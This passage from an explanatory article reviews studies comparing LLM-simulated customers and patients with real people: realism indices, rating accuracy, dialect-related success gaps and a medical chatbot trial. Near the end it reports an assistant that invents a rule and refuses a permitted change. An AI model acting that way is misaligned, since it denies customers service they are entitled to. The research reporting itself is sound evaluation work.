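If polite words appeared in 10% of people's messages and 30% of the simulated customer's, for example, the score would be 50. The overall index averages six scores: four for behaviour, one for how closely the simulated customer's ratings of the assistant match people's, and one for how closely the assistant's success rates with the two match. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated customer, played by DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0.

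Communication style accounts for the largest part of that gap: DeepSeek scored 45 and people scored 87. Simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike, tended to give all their information at the start, and rarely seemed unsure. When the assistant made a mistake, they tried something else without complaint, while a person might have objected. According to Zhou and colleagues, this behavior makes the assistant's success rate higher than it is with people.

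The individual scores for success rates are less discouraging. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the assistant's success with simulated and real customers at each level. With GPT-4o as the customer, the average gap was 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. The gap was smaller than in *Lost in Simulation*, perhaps because Zhou and colleagues used more tasks and averaged difficulty over all the simulated customers, which reduces the effect of chance.

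A simulated customer that behaves more like a person doesn't necessarily predict an assistant's success with real people better. GPT-5.1 resembled people more than GPT-4o did in communication style, and far more in how it reacted to mistakes, but its gap in success rates was 17.2 points. Xie and colleagues found something similar using the same index. On retail tasks, their most humanlike simulated user followed a fixed rule and wrote in fragments. It scored 79.6, against 72.0 for the ordinary user, but GPT-5.4 did 4.9 points better with it, so a more realistic user isn't always harder for an assistant to help.

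Simulated customers are much worse at judging the service. GPT-5.1, acting as the customer, overrated the assistant's human-likeness by 55% of the scale and its overall quality by 18%. τ-bench's own score could not replace people's ratings, since it had little to do with how good they thought the conversation was. PersonaChatBench similarly found a gap between finishing tasks and meeting users' needs.

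### Whose English?

Seshadri and colleagues also found that the assistant served some people much worse than others. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who said they spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% of the time with black Americans who said they spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate is based on only 22 people.

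The simulated customer was also a poorer guide to how assistants fare with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between success rates with simulated and real users was 20.3 points for them and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Differences between young adults in the four countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

In the email assistant experiment described earlier, adding dialect features to questions lowered accuracy only slightly. The two results don't conflict, because the dialects, models and tasks differ. But a program that rewrites a request changes only its grammar, so this kind of simulation misses any differences between real groups of speakers in what they say first, how they answer questions and when they give up.

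### Models trained to imitate users

Most simulated users are models trained to be helpful assistants, which may explain why they are so cooperative. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues instead used real chat logs to train a model, UserLM-8B, to write the user's next message. GPT-4o succeeded in 57.4% of simulated conversations about code and mathematics when UserLM-8B played the user, and in 74.6% when an assistant model did.

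They interpret the lower score as a sign that realistic users are harder to help. That is plausible, but a small model might also lower the score by forgetting part of the task, as τ-Trait's simulated customers did, and the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

UserLM-8B did poorly in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, with an overall index of 62.0. It reacted to the assistant's mistakes fairly realistically (80.0) but gave information very differently from how people do (50.8). Three other models trained for user simulation or humanlike conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2. All four scored below the 69.5 of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model about the same size as UserLM-8B, so small size can't be the whole explanation. A model that imitates people chatting with a public chatbot may not resemble people following a script to exchange a water bottle, because the tasks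 are different.

### Patients and a chatbot

People can also fail in ways that tests such as τ-bench don't cover, because in those tests the assistant takes the final action. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial, led from Oxford, in which 1,298 members of the British public judged ten medical scenarios. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. The trial measured how often participants named a relevant condition and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home.

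| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important symptoms, so their requests were underspecified. But in other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition and the participant didn't include it in the final answer. Clarifying the symptoms would not fix that second problem.

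Bean, Payne and colleagues also had language models play the patients, but these simulated conversations did not predict the failures that occurred with real people. A simulated patient will probably use the right answer if it appears in a chatbot's reply, whereas a worried person may not recognise it among several suggestions. The three models tested are now old, and newer ones may explain themselves better. But the trial shows that a model's knowledge and its success with simulated patients may not predict whether it helps real people.

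The participants in all three human studies were still acting out written scenarios. A researcher had decided what they wanted, and nobody's money or health was at stake. This makes it possible to score the results, but the studies can't show how people behave when they are unsure what they want or really change their minds. A participant who has just read that she wants the cheapest pet bed is also less likely to forget it than a real customer who has other things to think about.

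### What an unrealistic user can still show

Simulation gives researchers control they can't have with real people. Someone who has exchanged the keyboard once already knows what the assistant will ask, so she can't repeat the conversation as if it were new. A simulated customer can repeat it hundreds of times, with and without a missing detail, and can have the same opportunities to change its mind with several agents. Even a study with 451 participants had only three people per task, far too few to measure how reliably an assistant completes any one task.

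Some conclusions hold even when the simulated user behaves oddly. An assistant that invents a rule and refuses a permitted change, as in the laptop example, could make the same mistake with anyone. And if two purchases fit a request equally well and nothing else distinguishes them, no assistant can reliably choose the right one without more information.

Comparisons between clear and faulty requests are somewhat less reliable. An experiment that changes only the request can show that the fault lowered the assistant's performance with that simulated user. If performance also drops with several quite different simulated users, it probably drops with people too. These experiments don't establish how large the drop would be with people, because that depends on how they respond to the assistant's questions. A missing detail does little harm if the customer supplies it when asked, but much more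 if she ignores the question.

The benefit of asking questions depends on the user for the same reason. On Retail, Just Ask beat No Ask by about 18 points with the default customer, who never refuses to answer. Zhang and colleagues didn't run No Ask with the other personas, so their results don't show whether asking an avoidant customer helps.

Rankings of similar agents are even less reliable, as the comparisons between Self-Evolving and Just Ask suggest. Seshadri and colleagues found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer raised the same assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. If two developers used different simulated customers, a lead of a few points would be very weak evidence that one assistant was better.

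An absolute success rate is the hardest result to apply to real people because it depends on the mix of customers the assistant meets. Just Ask would complete about 72% of the Retail tasks if half the customers were rational and half dependent, but about 54% if half were rational and half avoidant. A shop could estimate its own mix by observing its customers, but it would first have to check whether they resemble any of the five personas.
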